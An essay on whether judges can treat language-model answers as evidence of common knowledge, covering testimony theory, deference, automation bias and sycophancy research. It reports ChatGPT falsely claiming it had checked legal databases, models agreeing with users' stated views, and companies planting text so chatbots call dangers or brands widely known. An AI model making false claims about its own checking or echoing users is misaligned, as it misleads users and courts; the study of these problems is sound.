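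A stricter standard lowers the score, since a model that was right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time if its errors were independent. The result also depends on how the researchers chose the questions, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a judge's typed question would not. Even so, it shows that a leading model can answer wrongly when a question that ordinary people find easy is reworded, so mixed answers from a model are poor evidence that the public is unsure.

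### From word meaning to common knowledge

The arithmetic of repeated answers applies to any question, and so does the risk that the wording will determine the result. Newsom's reason for trusting the training text is weaker for common knowledge than for language. Anyone who writes that the landscapers put in a path unintentionally shows how they use those words, and a model can learn from every such sentence. People reveal what they know about parked cars this way much less often, because of reporting bias.

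Even for language, Purushothama and colleagues think models probably draw more on what people say about words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. The equivalent for common knowledge would be text claiming that "everybody knows" something, which people often write when they are trying to win an argument.

Popular usage also settles what a word means. If nearly everyone in a town called trampoline work "landscaping", the word would ordinarily include trampoline work there, and the town could not be wrong about that. So a model that gives the correct meaning of a word has also given the popular one. Popularity doesn't settle facts, so a model can give the correct answer to a factual question without giving the popular one, as the niobium answer showed.

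The common core of a model's answers is less useful for judging whether a fact is commonly known than for finding a typical meaning, which is what Newsom wanted. Thirty similar definitions can supply a typical meaning even if a fifth of the public understands the phrase differently, but someone asking whether a fact is commonly known needs to know about such a minority. In Arbel's replications, the models agreed on which details matter to people, but their agreement didn't show how much those details matter. The spread of a model's answers can't supply the missing information, because it depends on the temperature setting and not on how many people disagree.

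Local knowledge is easy to miss for the same reason. In *Snell*, Newsom mentioned that "toboggan" can mean a knitted cap in the American South and Midlands. When he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, it described only a sled. Repeating the question would probably have produced the same answer, even though the Eleventh Circuit covers three Southern states, Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

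The two subjects overlap when a judge asks how people would understand a rule in context. In an article that Sandgrund summarises, Newsom and his clerk Alana Frederick (2026) distinguish the meaning of words from people's understanding of them, which depends on unstated background assumptions. In one of their examples, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Most passengers would presumably see, from what they know about trains and pets, that the rule was not meant for snails. A model that lists the dictionary senses of "animal" would miss this. A federal court in Illinois faced a similar problem in March 2026, in a defamation case about statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. The defendants offered an AI system's answer as evidence that "groomer" could innocently mean a bridegroom, a royal servant or someone who looks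 after animals. The court replied that the only obvious meaning in that setting was the abusive one, and that Newsom did not have this use of AI in mind.

Sandgrund also describes asking various models, over nearly three years, about Wilderness Frisbee, an obscure game he had written up in a magazine for Colorado lawyers. He believes his article was the only published source. The models gave a different answer every time, with more and more invented detail, until June 2026, when three leading models all described the game accurately and consistently. Their agreement was good evidence that they were drawing on his article, but the game was no better known than before.

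## Whether a model's answer is testimony and when to defer to it

Suppose a judge asks a model whether most adults in Washington know that a dog left in a hot car is in danger, and it answers, "Yes, most people know this." The judge has no survey, and asking again would add little, so she has to decide whether to take the model's word for it.

Most of what anyone knows about history, science or other people's lives comes from testimony, that is, from being told. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about when a hearer is entitled to believe what a speaker says. They had human speakers in mind, and some think these theories do not apply to chatbots at all.

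### When a hearer may believe a speaker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* begins with two cases. In one, a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night. In the other, a stranger tells you the same thing. You are clearly justified in believing your friend, but it is less clear that you are justified in believing the stranger.

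Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think a hearer always needs positive reasons to consider testimony reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. On this view, when a friend tells me he has a puppy, I hear him say so, remember that people who told me such things were usually right, and infer that he has one. Testimony then gives me nothing beyond what perception, memory and inference provide.

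C. A. J. Coady, in his 1992 book *Testimony*, objected that nobody could gather such reasons about testimony in general. To confirm that Alice was right I might need Bill's word, and to confirm Bill's I might need Carly's, so the checking would either be circular or never end. And no one has time to verify more than a small part of what others have told her about medicine or history. Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right. *The Epistemology of Testimony*, on the website Metanexus, describes it as "in many respects on a par with perception, memory, and deductive inference". On this non-reductionist view, a hearer may believe what a speaker tells her unless she has reason to doubt it.

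Elizabeth Fricker defends a narrower form of reductionism. She points out that the same friends may be very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics, so a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject and on this occasion. Fricker thinks Coady's side makes people gullible, because it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger as long as nothing looked suspicious. Three-year-olds are a problem for her own view because they learn from their parents long before they could check their parents' record, so she has proposed exempting young children.

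Jennifer Lackey takes something from each side. In one of her examples, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and seems to report that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe the report, and Lackey thinks accepting it would be irrational. But she also thinks reductionists demand too much of the hearer. On her view, the hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable.

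The philosopher Sanford Goldberg gives an example of why the speaker's actual reliability matters. Fred, who is normally truthful, tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day. Fred is making it up, but by luck Barney was there. Wilma's belief is true and she was not careless, yet she does not seem to know where Barney was. A user is in the same position when a model gives an invented percentage that happens to match a survey.

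Chatbots fall somewhere between the reliable friend and the alien notebook. Many users have years of experience with them, mostly on tasks where they soon notice a bad answer, such as writing code, because the code will not run. By Fricker's standard, this gives them reason to trust a chatbot about code, but not about how many people know a fact, because they rarely find out whether those answers are right.

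A non-reductionist could extend the default right to believe from people to machines, but would need a new argument to do so. Thomas Reid, an early defender of the default, thought that God or nature had disposed humans to tell the truth and given them some sense of when to distrust a speaker, but nobody has an inborn sense of when a language model is guessing. The default also lapses when there is reason for doubt, and the studies in which models rated hard questions as easy give such a reason. Anyone who knows of those studies needs evidence that the model is good at this kind of question, even if non-reductionists are right about human testimony.

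### The argument that models cannot testify

Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, describes an orthodox view on which chatbots are not sources of testimony at all. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces that view to three assumptions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A testifier must intend to convey information.
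2. A testifier must be answerable for what she says, so that others can fault her if it is false.
3. A testifier must be someone a hearer can trust, and not merely rely on.
4. A language model has no intentions, cannot answer for anything and cannot be an object of trust.
5. Therefore a language model cannot testify.

Faria's version also requires a testifier to believe what it says. Lackey gives a well-known counterexample to the related idea that a speaker can pass on only what she knows. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because it is in the textbook. She does not believe it, but her pupils can come to know it from her. So a model's lack of beliefs does not by itself show that nobody can learn from it.

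The first premise also has exceptions. Readers learn about Sylvia Plath's life from diaries published after her death, even if she never intended anyone to read them. Lackey therefore counts a communication as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information. That definition alone would seem to include chatbots' answers. Lackey excludes them by adding that testimony comes from persons, who have intentions, desires and motives, though she uses "person" broadly enough to include non-human animals.

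The second premise is more plausible. Goldberg notes that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the computer, but not the computer itself. Some philosophers go further and hold that a speaker's assurance itself justifies the hearer's belief, in a way that evidence cannot. Lackey objects using the example of an eavesdropper. If your friend assures you that the ice cream shop is open and Evelyn overhears, she seems to have as good a reason as you to believe it, even though your friend didn't assure her of anything.

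A guarantee may therefore add nothing by itself, but a speaker who will be held responsible for mistakes has a motive to be careful, and that is evidence of reliability. With a model, it is the developer who has this motive, and only for mistakes that somebody notices, and few people would notice a wrong answer about what the public knows.

The third premise comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Someone who says she trusts a bridge really trusts the people who built and maintain it. This seems right about trust, but a judge needs a model's estimate to be accurate, not the model to be loyal, so reliance is enough.

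Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model's answer is not testimony, and people can learn from things that are not testimony. Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but accepts that a passenger who discovers that no human is speaking still has good grounds to believe the announcement. Those grounds presumably include the railway's practice of making its announcements match what its trains are doing. No comparable practice makes a chatbot's statements about public knowledge match what the public knows.

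### Quasi-testimony, imagined testifiers and instruments

Freiman and the philosopher Boaz Miller earlier used the term "quasi-testimony" for statements that machines produce. Freiman now prefers "AI-testimony", which has to meet three conditions. The output must state or imply a proposition, an AI system must generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the hearer must experience it much as she would experience a person's testimony. A recorded railway announcement and a text message from Freiman's brother that his phone reads aloud both fail the second condition. The people and companies behind an AI system remain responsible for the truth of its testimony.

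Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that a new name does not help anyone decide what to believe. He also thinks the definition may leave out cases that matter. For example, a student gives several models an essay question and hands in the answer she likes best. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. A human was arguably directly involved, because the student chose the answer. The same difficulty would arise if a lawyer asked three chatbots what everybody knows and quoted the most helpful reply.

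Bell proposes keeping the ordinary concept of testimony and reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier. He adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogies. On his version, a conclusion about human speakers also applies to a machine if the two have similar observable features, those features explain the conclusion in the human case, and no known difference between them prevents it from applying to the machine. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their past accuracy, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks the same features should guide a choice between two AI systems, since none of these features depends on whether the source has intentions.

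This works well for past accuracy. If a source has usually been right about how many people know things, that is a reason to believe it, whatever it is made of. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people, because models that learned from similar text tend to make the same mistakes. But Bell allows us to adjust the imagined human to fit the machine. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, he suggests imagining a nurse who lacks the usual emotional responses. For questions about common knowledge, a suitable human might be somebody who has read an enormous amount but has never lived among other people. We would readily ask her about niobium, but would hesitate to rely on her for what other people know.

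Bell concedes that his method is less useful for questions that depend on how a system is built, such as how training on human ratings affects the credibility of its answers. This is a serious limit here, because people and models estimate what others know in very different ways.

A third option is to treat the model as an instrument. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues group beliefs formed from a model's output with beliefs formed by reading a thermometer, though they note that a user can also question a chatbot further and challenge its premises. In March 2023, one of them asked Google and ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted. Google's search page gave 1503, which they count as correct, and ChatGPT gave 1802.

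If a model's answer is treated as an instrument reading rather than testimony, its sincerity doesn't matter, but people need to know what it measures and how large its errors are. They can check a thermometer in melting ice, and they would have to check a model's claims about what most people know against survey results. On this view, Judge Deahl's question in *Ross* measured the danger to dogs, not what people know about it.

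However, a model's errors vary with the subject, the wording of the question and the version, whereas a thermometer that is accurate in one kitchen will usually be accurate in the next. Even so, the instrument view is probably the most useful of the three for a court, because a court that adopts it knows what evidence to ask for.

### Why the usual checks fail with chatbots

Few users have test results for the question they want to ask, so they rely on the methods they use to judge a website or a stranger. In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus examines five of these methods and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

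One way to decide whether to trust an answer is to consider whether its source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of what people write but no independent model of the world. He considers a counterexample, a model trained only on records of the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training mixes Othello games with gossip about Othello and essays on Shakespeare's play, any of which might affect its next move. He also cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

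Magnus wrote this in 2023 and 2024. Many chatbots can now search for sources, and a model that does as well as GPT-5 did on medical exams has a fair claim to some authority on medicine, regardless of how it represents the world. His argument is stronger for common knowledge, because people seldom write down what they all know, so a model of what people write may be less useful to a judge than it seems.

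Readers also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject along with its content. A chatbot can produce the language without having learned the content. Style is little help in judging claims about what the public knows, even when a person makes them, because such claims require no special vocabulary.

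A reader can also ask whether the claim itself is plausible. Magnus once asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which must be wrong because Popper and Lewis aren't in the name. But he thinks plausibility can only help a user reject a chatbot's claims, because a chatbot does not mark the difference between a guess and an assertion as a sincere speaker would. Plausibility can even mislead a user who is judging the claim "most people know this", since the claim will sound most plausible to someone who already knows the fact.

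Another method is to test a source on topics one already understands and, if it does well, trust it on related ones. Magnus calls this "calibration", a different use of the word from the one in earlier sections. ChatGPT gave him quite good answers about inductive risk, a widely discussed topic closely related to the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, but got the thesis itself wrong. A human source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does, but a chatbot's reliability on one topic is a poor guide to its reliability on the next. A judge could make the same mistake by checking a model on veterinary facts and then trusting it about what dog owners know.

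The last method is to consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, for much the same reason that Newsom's thirty answers were worth only a few independent ones. He also asks why a user who is going to consult traditional sources as well should consult a chatbot at all. One reason is that a chatbot can find those sources easily, and another is that models can improve a small survey, as Bang and colleagues found.

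Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody should ever trust a chatbot, but he doubts that a reliability figure would settle whether to trust one, since developers keep changing their systems and accuracy varies with the topic and the prompt. This is a good objection to a single figure for "ChatGPT", but a weaker one to a test of one fixed version on one kind of question. A user who relied on such a test would not have to vet the chatbot herself, because she would be trusting the testers, whom she can vet in the ordinary ways.

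### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If a source passes such a test and is better than the judge at estimating what people know, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief gives a hearer a reason that "replaces" her other reasons rather than adding to them. She calls this preemption. On this view, a patient who hears from a good doctor that a rash is harmless should stop weighing her own amateur evidence about it.

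Zagzebski supports this with an argument from track records that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz also makes. Suppose an authority is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, you are right about 60%, and the authority's errors are independent of yours. You will disagree on 42% of all questions, with the authority right on 36% and you right on 6%, so the authority will be right in six out of seven disagreements. If you sometimes follow your own view in a disagreement without being able to tell when you are right, you will be right less often than if you always defer.

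Even so, preemption has limits. If a doctor who used to give sound advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as an authority. Lackey thinks preemption has a more basic problem. If a generally reliable pastor tells a woman in his congregation that women are inferior to men, preemption would require her to set aside every reason she has for thinking otherwise.

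Lackey and others hold instead that an authority's word is a very strong reason that a hearer should add to the reasons she already has. In the example above, adding your own reasons doesn't change which answer you choose, but it changes how sure you should be. The chance that the authority is right rises to 93% when you agree with it and falls to 86% when you disagree. Preemption would leave that chance at 90% in both cases.

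The two views lead to different answers when the hearer has unusually good evidence. If you are 95% reliable on a question, perhaps because you saw the event yourself, and the authority disagrees with you, you have about a 68% chance of being right. A hearer who had given up her own reasons would defer to the authority and usually be wrong in such cases.

*Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices* (Leonard, 2025) raises a new problem for the view that authorities give hearers a different kind of reason than other speakers do.

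*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies both views to AI systems. Lange accepts that some systems could be authorities, because he thinks authority depends on being better placed and more reliable, not on having beliefs. Preemption then looks even more attractive than it does with people, since a machine does not get tired and may be far more accurate than its user. But he argues that the objections to it also become stronger. Users may wrongly assume that a successful system has already taken their reasons into account. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict is left with none, whereas a human colleague could usually have given her reasons for the verdict.

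Lange therefore thinks a user should add an AI system's output to her own reasons. In practice, the user should defer by default but withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable source gives a conflicting answer, or if she has evidence that plausibly did not factor into the system's output.

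This rule is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. The user defers when none of the four exceptions applies, and the rule doesn't tell her how much weight to give the system's output when one of them does. Still, the exceptions are a useful checklist, and several apply to the answer "most people know this." Researchers have tested models on national opinion polls but not on what adults in Washington know about dogs. Models also tend to underestimate how hard people find questions, a repeated error that would lead them to overstate how many people know something. A judge may well have evidence the model lacks, such as a local campaign about dogs in cars. Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities and that narrow systems for reading medical images come closest.

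A judge can use a model's answer as evidence without deferring to it. Suppose a model estimates that 90% of local adults know a fact, and earlier tests suggest that its estimates of this kind are worth about 20 respondents. A court official then asks 30 randomly chosen adults, and 21 of them (70%) know it. Weighting the two figures by number of respondents gives (20 × 90% + 30 × 70%) ÷ 50, or 78%. A judge who treated the model as an authority in Zagzebski's sense would stay at 90%. The weight of 20 is hard to establish because nobody has measured how many respondents a model's estimate of local knowledge is worth.

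### Who could be an authority on what most people know

Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, under which an authority is always relative to a particular person. The authority must be much better placed than that person in some area, and able and willing to help, and the person must correctly recognise this. A model might therefore be an authority on American common knowledge for a visitor who has just arrived from abroad, but not for a pollster in Ohio. Whether it is an authority for a judge depends on whether its answers are more accurate than the judge's own guesses, which nobody seems to have tested.

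Zagzebski thinks of an authority as someone who does what I would do if I had the time and skill. To find out what most people know, I would ask a large random sample of them, so the best authority is whoever has done that. Expertise in the subject does not help much. A vet knows more than almost anyone about heatstroke in dogs, but the owners she meets are people who take their dogs to the vet, and they may not be typical. The curse of knowledge may also lead her to overestimate what other people know.

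An ordinary member of the public is a sample of one from the population in question, which gives her some authority that a model lacks. She is normally the best source on whether she herself knew something. But when she says that most people know it, she is guessing about strangers, and being a member of the public doesn't make her an authority on what they know.

Twelve jurors have more authority on what is commonly known than one person does, but still not very much. If 90% of the public knew a fact, twelve randomly chosen people would all know it 28% of the time, and if 78% knew it, all twelve would know it about 5% of the time. So when a jury unanimously finds something obvious, that shows it is probably widely known, but not that nearly everyone knows it. Jurors are also not quite a random sample, since lawyers can have some of them removed.

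Unlike twelve answers from a model, the jurors' answers would still be a small survey of the right population. Magnus quotes the sociologist Harry Collins's rule that one should never treat an instrument as "a participant in social knowledge" without a good reason that one can explain clearly. Collins's phrase applies almost literally to common knowledge, because the participants are the people whose knowledge is in question.

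### A witness, a pollster or hearsay

A model resembles a witness mainly in its manner. It answers questions in sentences, adapts to the questioner and can sound confident or hesitant. But a witness reports what she perceived, and a lawyer can test her report by asking where she was standing. A model can't usefully be questioned this way because it did not perceive what it reports. If a lawyer asks how it knows that most people are aware of something, it will generate a plausible explanation, but ChatGPT's false claim to have checked the legal databases shows that such an explanation may not describe what happened.

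An expert witness is a closer match for a language model, since experts may rely on things they have read. But an expert must also explain her method to the court, and an expert on public knowledge who had no data and had only read widely would be easy to challenge.

When a model answers "about 85%", the figure looks like a poll result, but the model has not surveyed anyone. A pollster can name the population, the question, the date and the number of respondents, from which anyone can estimate the sampling error. The model's figure has no sample size, so readers can estimate its accuracy only from earlier tests.

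A model's figure may appear nowhere in its training text, but that alone is no reason to reject it, because sources can legitimately produce knowledge that none of their contributors had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a United Nations commission that reported on population changes across the Americas. Some members had studied the north, some the centre and some the south, and none knew the whole picture until the report came out. A poll also does this when it combines a thousand separate answers. An outsider could check each part of these results by going back to the commission's members or the pollster's records, but a user cannot break a model's "85%" down into the contributions of individual people.

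A model's answer resembles hearsay in that the writers of the training text are absent and nobody can cross-examine them. It is an unusual kind of hearsay, because the court cannot learn who the writers were or how many there were, and many of them may have been repeating one another. The closest everyday equivalent is a rumour, which also arrives without a source and can seem better supported each time someone repeats it. A rumour that everybody knows something may be true, but it is weak evidence until someone traces it to people who were in a position to know.

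A model that searches the web, finds a survey of what people know and reports the result is passing on a pollster's work, and the judge can open the survey and cite it instead of the model. A model with no survey to cite is most like a forecaster who has read many polls and is predicting the result of one that nobody has taken. Courts and users can reasonably listen to such a forecaster, but they would want to check her past predictions of this kind against the results.

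## Risks of deferring to models, and the safeguards proposed

Most people who ask a chatbot what is commonly known will not first check how accurate it has been. The harm this does depends on how readily they accept wrong answers, which psychologists have begun to measure.

### Trust that outruns the record

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, compared with people working alone, those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted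 80% of its wrong answers. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

Accepting answers without much thought can still be sensible. If the two effects stayed the same size, people would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also argues that deferring may be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Participants rejected more wrong answers when the researchers paid them for accuracy and immediately told them whether they were right, though the chatbot's errors still lowered their scores. People who ask a chatbot what the public knows usually get no such feedback.

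People also overrate chatbots on tasks other than puzzles. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, and called the difference the "calibration gap". According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, people generally overestimate how accurate the answers are, but explanations that convey uncertainty can help.

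Many chatbots now display text that looks like their reasoning, or a summary of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages deference in two stages. First, text about weighing evidence and revising assumptions makes the system appear to think. Then, people who believe machines are objective and cleverer than humans see it as worth deferring to. Yet the displayed steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it describes a medical study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

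Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested displayed reasoning directly. They showed high-school graduates a model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong. The percentages below follow from the accuracy figures the researchers report:

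| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a summary of that text | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text persuades people without informing them. Their figures are more favorable to it than their conclusion, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. But it did not help people spot errors. Showing arguments on both sides helped most with that, although each group had only 25 people and the six-point improvement over showing the answer alone could be chance.

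Citations can also lead people to trust an answer more than its quality warrants. In Łajewska and Balog's *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised people's trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions, and trust did not always match the quality of the answer. A chatbot might support "everybody knows this" with a link to a veterinary page that is accurate about dogs but has no evidence about what the public knows.

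People do not trust AI equally on every subject. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students mostly chose AI for factual matters, such as the year of the light bulb's invention, and people for social and moral ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but people may still ask AI whether something is commonly known, because that sounds like a factual matter even though it is a question about people.

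### Agreement with the person asking

Judge Deahl was pleased that ChatGPT's answers matched his common sense. Judge Newsom took comfort from getting thirty similar answers, although he worried about accepting a definition just because it matched what he already thought. Grimmelman and colleagues call this the "risk of projection" and reply that repetition does not remove it, since a user can defer to an answer because she likes it, whether she has seen it once or thirty times.

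The risk grows if the question reveals what the user thinks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's original one. Half the suggestions were correct. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%.

A common explanation for why models follow false claims is that post-training rewards them for pleasing people. Shapira and colleagues think this is only part of the reason, because models followed false claims even more often when the prompt attributed them to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Telling the model that only an independent grader would see its answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. Models seem to treat whatever is in the prompt as evidence, and to give a bare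 opinion too much weight. If so, a clerk who pastes in a brief claiming that "research shows everybody knows this" may sway the answer more than the judge's own opinion would.

Agreement from such a model is weak evidence that a view is correct. Suppose a judge tells the model her view, and it agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 78% of the time when she is wrong. If she had a 50% chance of being right, the model's agreement raises that only to 55%.

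Asking "Are you sure?" is also an unreliable check, because the question itself may cause a model to back down. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found two sets of internal components involved. One carries a stated opinion to the point in the model where it biases the recall of an answer. The other responds to pushback that contains no opinion, and suppresses the model's original correct answer in favour of a new one. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites research in which agreeable models made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

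A judge can keep her opinion out of the question and start a new chat for the opposite wording. Developers can train models to resist being swayed by users, but those models may also discount good evidence. Users rarely swayed Opus 5, but it also accepted suggestions from apparently reliable sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions meant to reduce deference to the user also made models less responsive to those sources. A model that ignored the judge's hunch might also ignore a good survey she pasted in.

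### People whom a single answer leaves out

Suppose 90% of a city's residents grew up there, and 95% of them know a certain fact. The other 10% arrived recently, and only 20% of them know it. Across the whole city, 87.5% of residents know the fact, so "most people know this" is correct, although four in five newcomers don't know it.

This matters most when a court uses what everybody knows to infer what a particular defendant must have known. In *Ross*, prosecutors had to show that the owner was aware of a strong likelihood of harm. A defendant from the uninformed tenth would not have had that awareness, but an answer about the city as a whole would count against her. A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss something that everyone in one town or trade knows, as ChatGPT missed the Southern meaning of "toboggan".

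Judges and national polls have the same weakness. A random sample of 400 residents would include only about 40 of the newcomers, so the figure for them would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Models estimate a group better when the question names it, and also when the prompt includes a real survey result for the whole population. But a model will usually produce a percentage for a group that has written almost nothing, in the same tone it uses for a group that has written a great deal.

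### Text written for models to find

American law generally does not require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers that everybody knows. A manufacturer sued for failing to warn would therefore benefit if chatbots described the danger as common knowledge. A company that wanted a court to treat its brand as famous would likewise benefit if chatbots described the brand as widely known. Either company could publish text in the hope that models would learn from it or find it in a search.

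The two fake papers about bixonimania, an invented disease, showed that planting false information can mislead chatbots. Experiments by Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason. Models followed a false claim more often when the prompt merely stated that its source had usually been right, and claims presented as the results of a lookup tool were especially influential. But the researchers put these claims directly into the prompt, so their findings apply more to pages a chatbot finds in a search than to text it learned from in training.

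Planted text should have the most effect on topics that little else has been written about. A few pages denying that hot cars endanger dogs would have to compete with years of warnings, whereas nobody had written about bixonimania before the planted text. Few people write about how many people know of a particular danger, so that topic is closer to bixonimania. Users can check who wrote the pages a chatbot cites, but not who wrote its training text.

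*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) recommends technical systems that record where information came from. Such records would help a court notice that a claim about public knowledge began with one of the parties, but they would not show whether the claim was true.

### When models change what they are supposed to measure

A model can also influence public belief without anyone intending it. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recently published American news articles. They also cite studies in which models affected people's political beliefs and choice of words. An article written by a model adds another mention of a claim even if nobody believes it, and later models may learn from the article.

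In a simple invented loop, 40% of people accept a claim, but a model answers that it is true and that most people know it. Each year a random tenth of the population asks the model and believes the answer, and nobody changes their mind back. The share who do not accept the claim therefore shrinks by a tenth every year:

| Years after the model's first answer | Share who accept the claim |
|---|---|
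| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 79% |

The model was wrong at first about what most people believed, but it was right two years later. Anyone who tested it against a survey in the tenth year would think it a good judge of public belief. The loop has taught the public something if the claim is true, but has created a popular misconception if it is false.

Real loops must be much slower, since far less than a tenth of the population asks about any one claim in a year, and people also hear from teachers, neighbours and newspapers. Existing studies cover separate parts of the loop. Shaw and Nave showed that people given the same wrong answer tend to adopt it, which would make their views more alike, but they studied people solving puzzles and did not track their beliefs over time.

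A survey taken ten years into a model's influence would still accurately measure what people believed then, but it would be a poor guide to what they believed before that influence, which is often what a court needs to know. Ross, for example, left her dog in the car in September 2023, and her case has since added to the text about dogs in hot cars. Dated surveys are the best protection, particularly those from before people used chatbots widely. New surveys could also ask respondents where they learned a fact.

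### Whether a chatbot could create common knowledge

The loop could be beneficial. If a billion people get the same true answer from one source, they will all know it, and the source will be a good guide to common knowledge because it created that knowledge. Schools and television news have long created common knowledge this way.

The number of users matters less than the number who ask about a given fact. If a model has a billion users and one in a thousand ever asks about dogs in hot cars, it informs a million people. A public warning campaign reaches people who never thought to ask, and they are most of the people who need the warning.

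Common knowledge in the strict sense, where everyone also knows that everyone knows, is even harder for a chatbot to create because its conversations are private. Its users are like the students who had each heard separately that the instructor would be late. A televised announcement works better because viewers can assume that others saw it too.

A chatbot could get round this if its answer to a question were itself a public fact. If everyone knew that it gave the same reply to anyone who asked, and that nearly everyone had asked, each person could work out what the others had heard. Today's chatbots vary their replies with the wording, the model and the user's stated opinion, so a user cannot safely assume that her neighbour got the same answer. Marchal and colleagues expect future systems to adapt more closely to each user's history and preferences, which would make that assumption even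 less safe. An identical notice shown to every user would work better, but it would inform people as a poster does, without relying on the chatbot's answers.

### Filling a gap in the prosecution's case

ChatGPT's reply to Deahl gave a temperature for the inside of a hot car. Nobody in *Ross* had measured that temperature, and this was the largest gap in the prosecution's case. A judge who relied on the reply would have filled the gap with a number that no witness had given and no lawyer had challenged.

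The opinions by Shanker and colleagues show how this can shift the burden of proof. Deahl thought that contrary evidence should override appeals to common knowledge, and pointed out that Ross had offered none. Shanker replied that a criminal defendant does not have to prove anything. If a court assumes that "everybody knows the car was dangerously hot", the defendant has to find evidence that it was not, even though the prosecution never proved that it was. A chatbot makes it easy to produce such an assumption for almost any missing fact.

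Deahl could fairly answer that prosecutors do not have to disprove every imaginable hypothesis, and that he had other evidence, including the animal control officer's testimony. He would have affirmed the conviction without ChatGPT. The danger is greater when the model's answer is the only support for a fact, and a reader of the judgment may not be able to tell when that is the case.

Shanker also went outside the evidence when he cited web pages about shade and dogs' coats. He used them to show that a possibility remained open, whereas ChatGPT's figure would have ruled one out. That difference matters in a criminal case because the prosecution must remove all reasonable doubt. Outside information can be wrong in either use, but an error that supplies a missing element of the crime can lead to a conviction.

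### Surveys of the people concerned

Courts already use surveys to find out what the public thinks. Trademark cases often depend on what buyers understand by a name, such as whether "Fish-Fri" means one company's coating mix or any coating for frying fish. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,000 trademark surveys in reported cases between 1991 and 2012. Experts have developed standard ways to choose respondents, order the questions and analyse the answers, and opposing lawyers attack any weakness they find.

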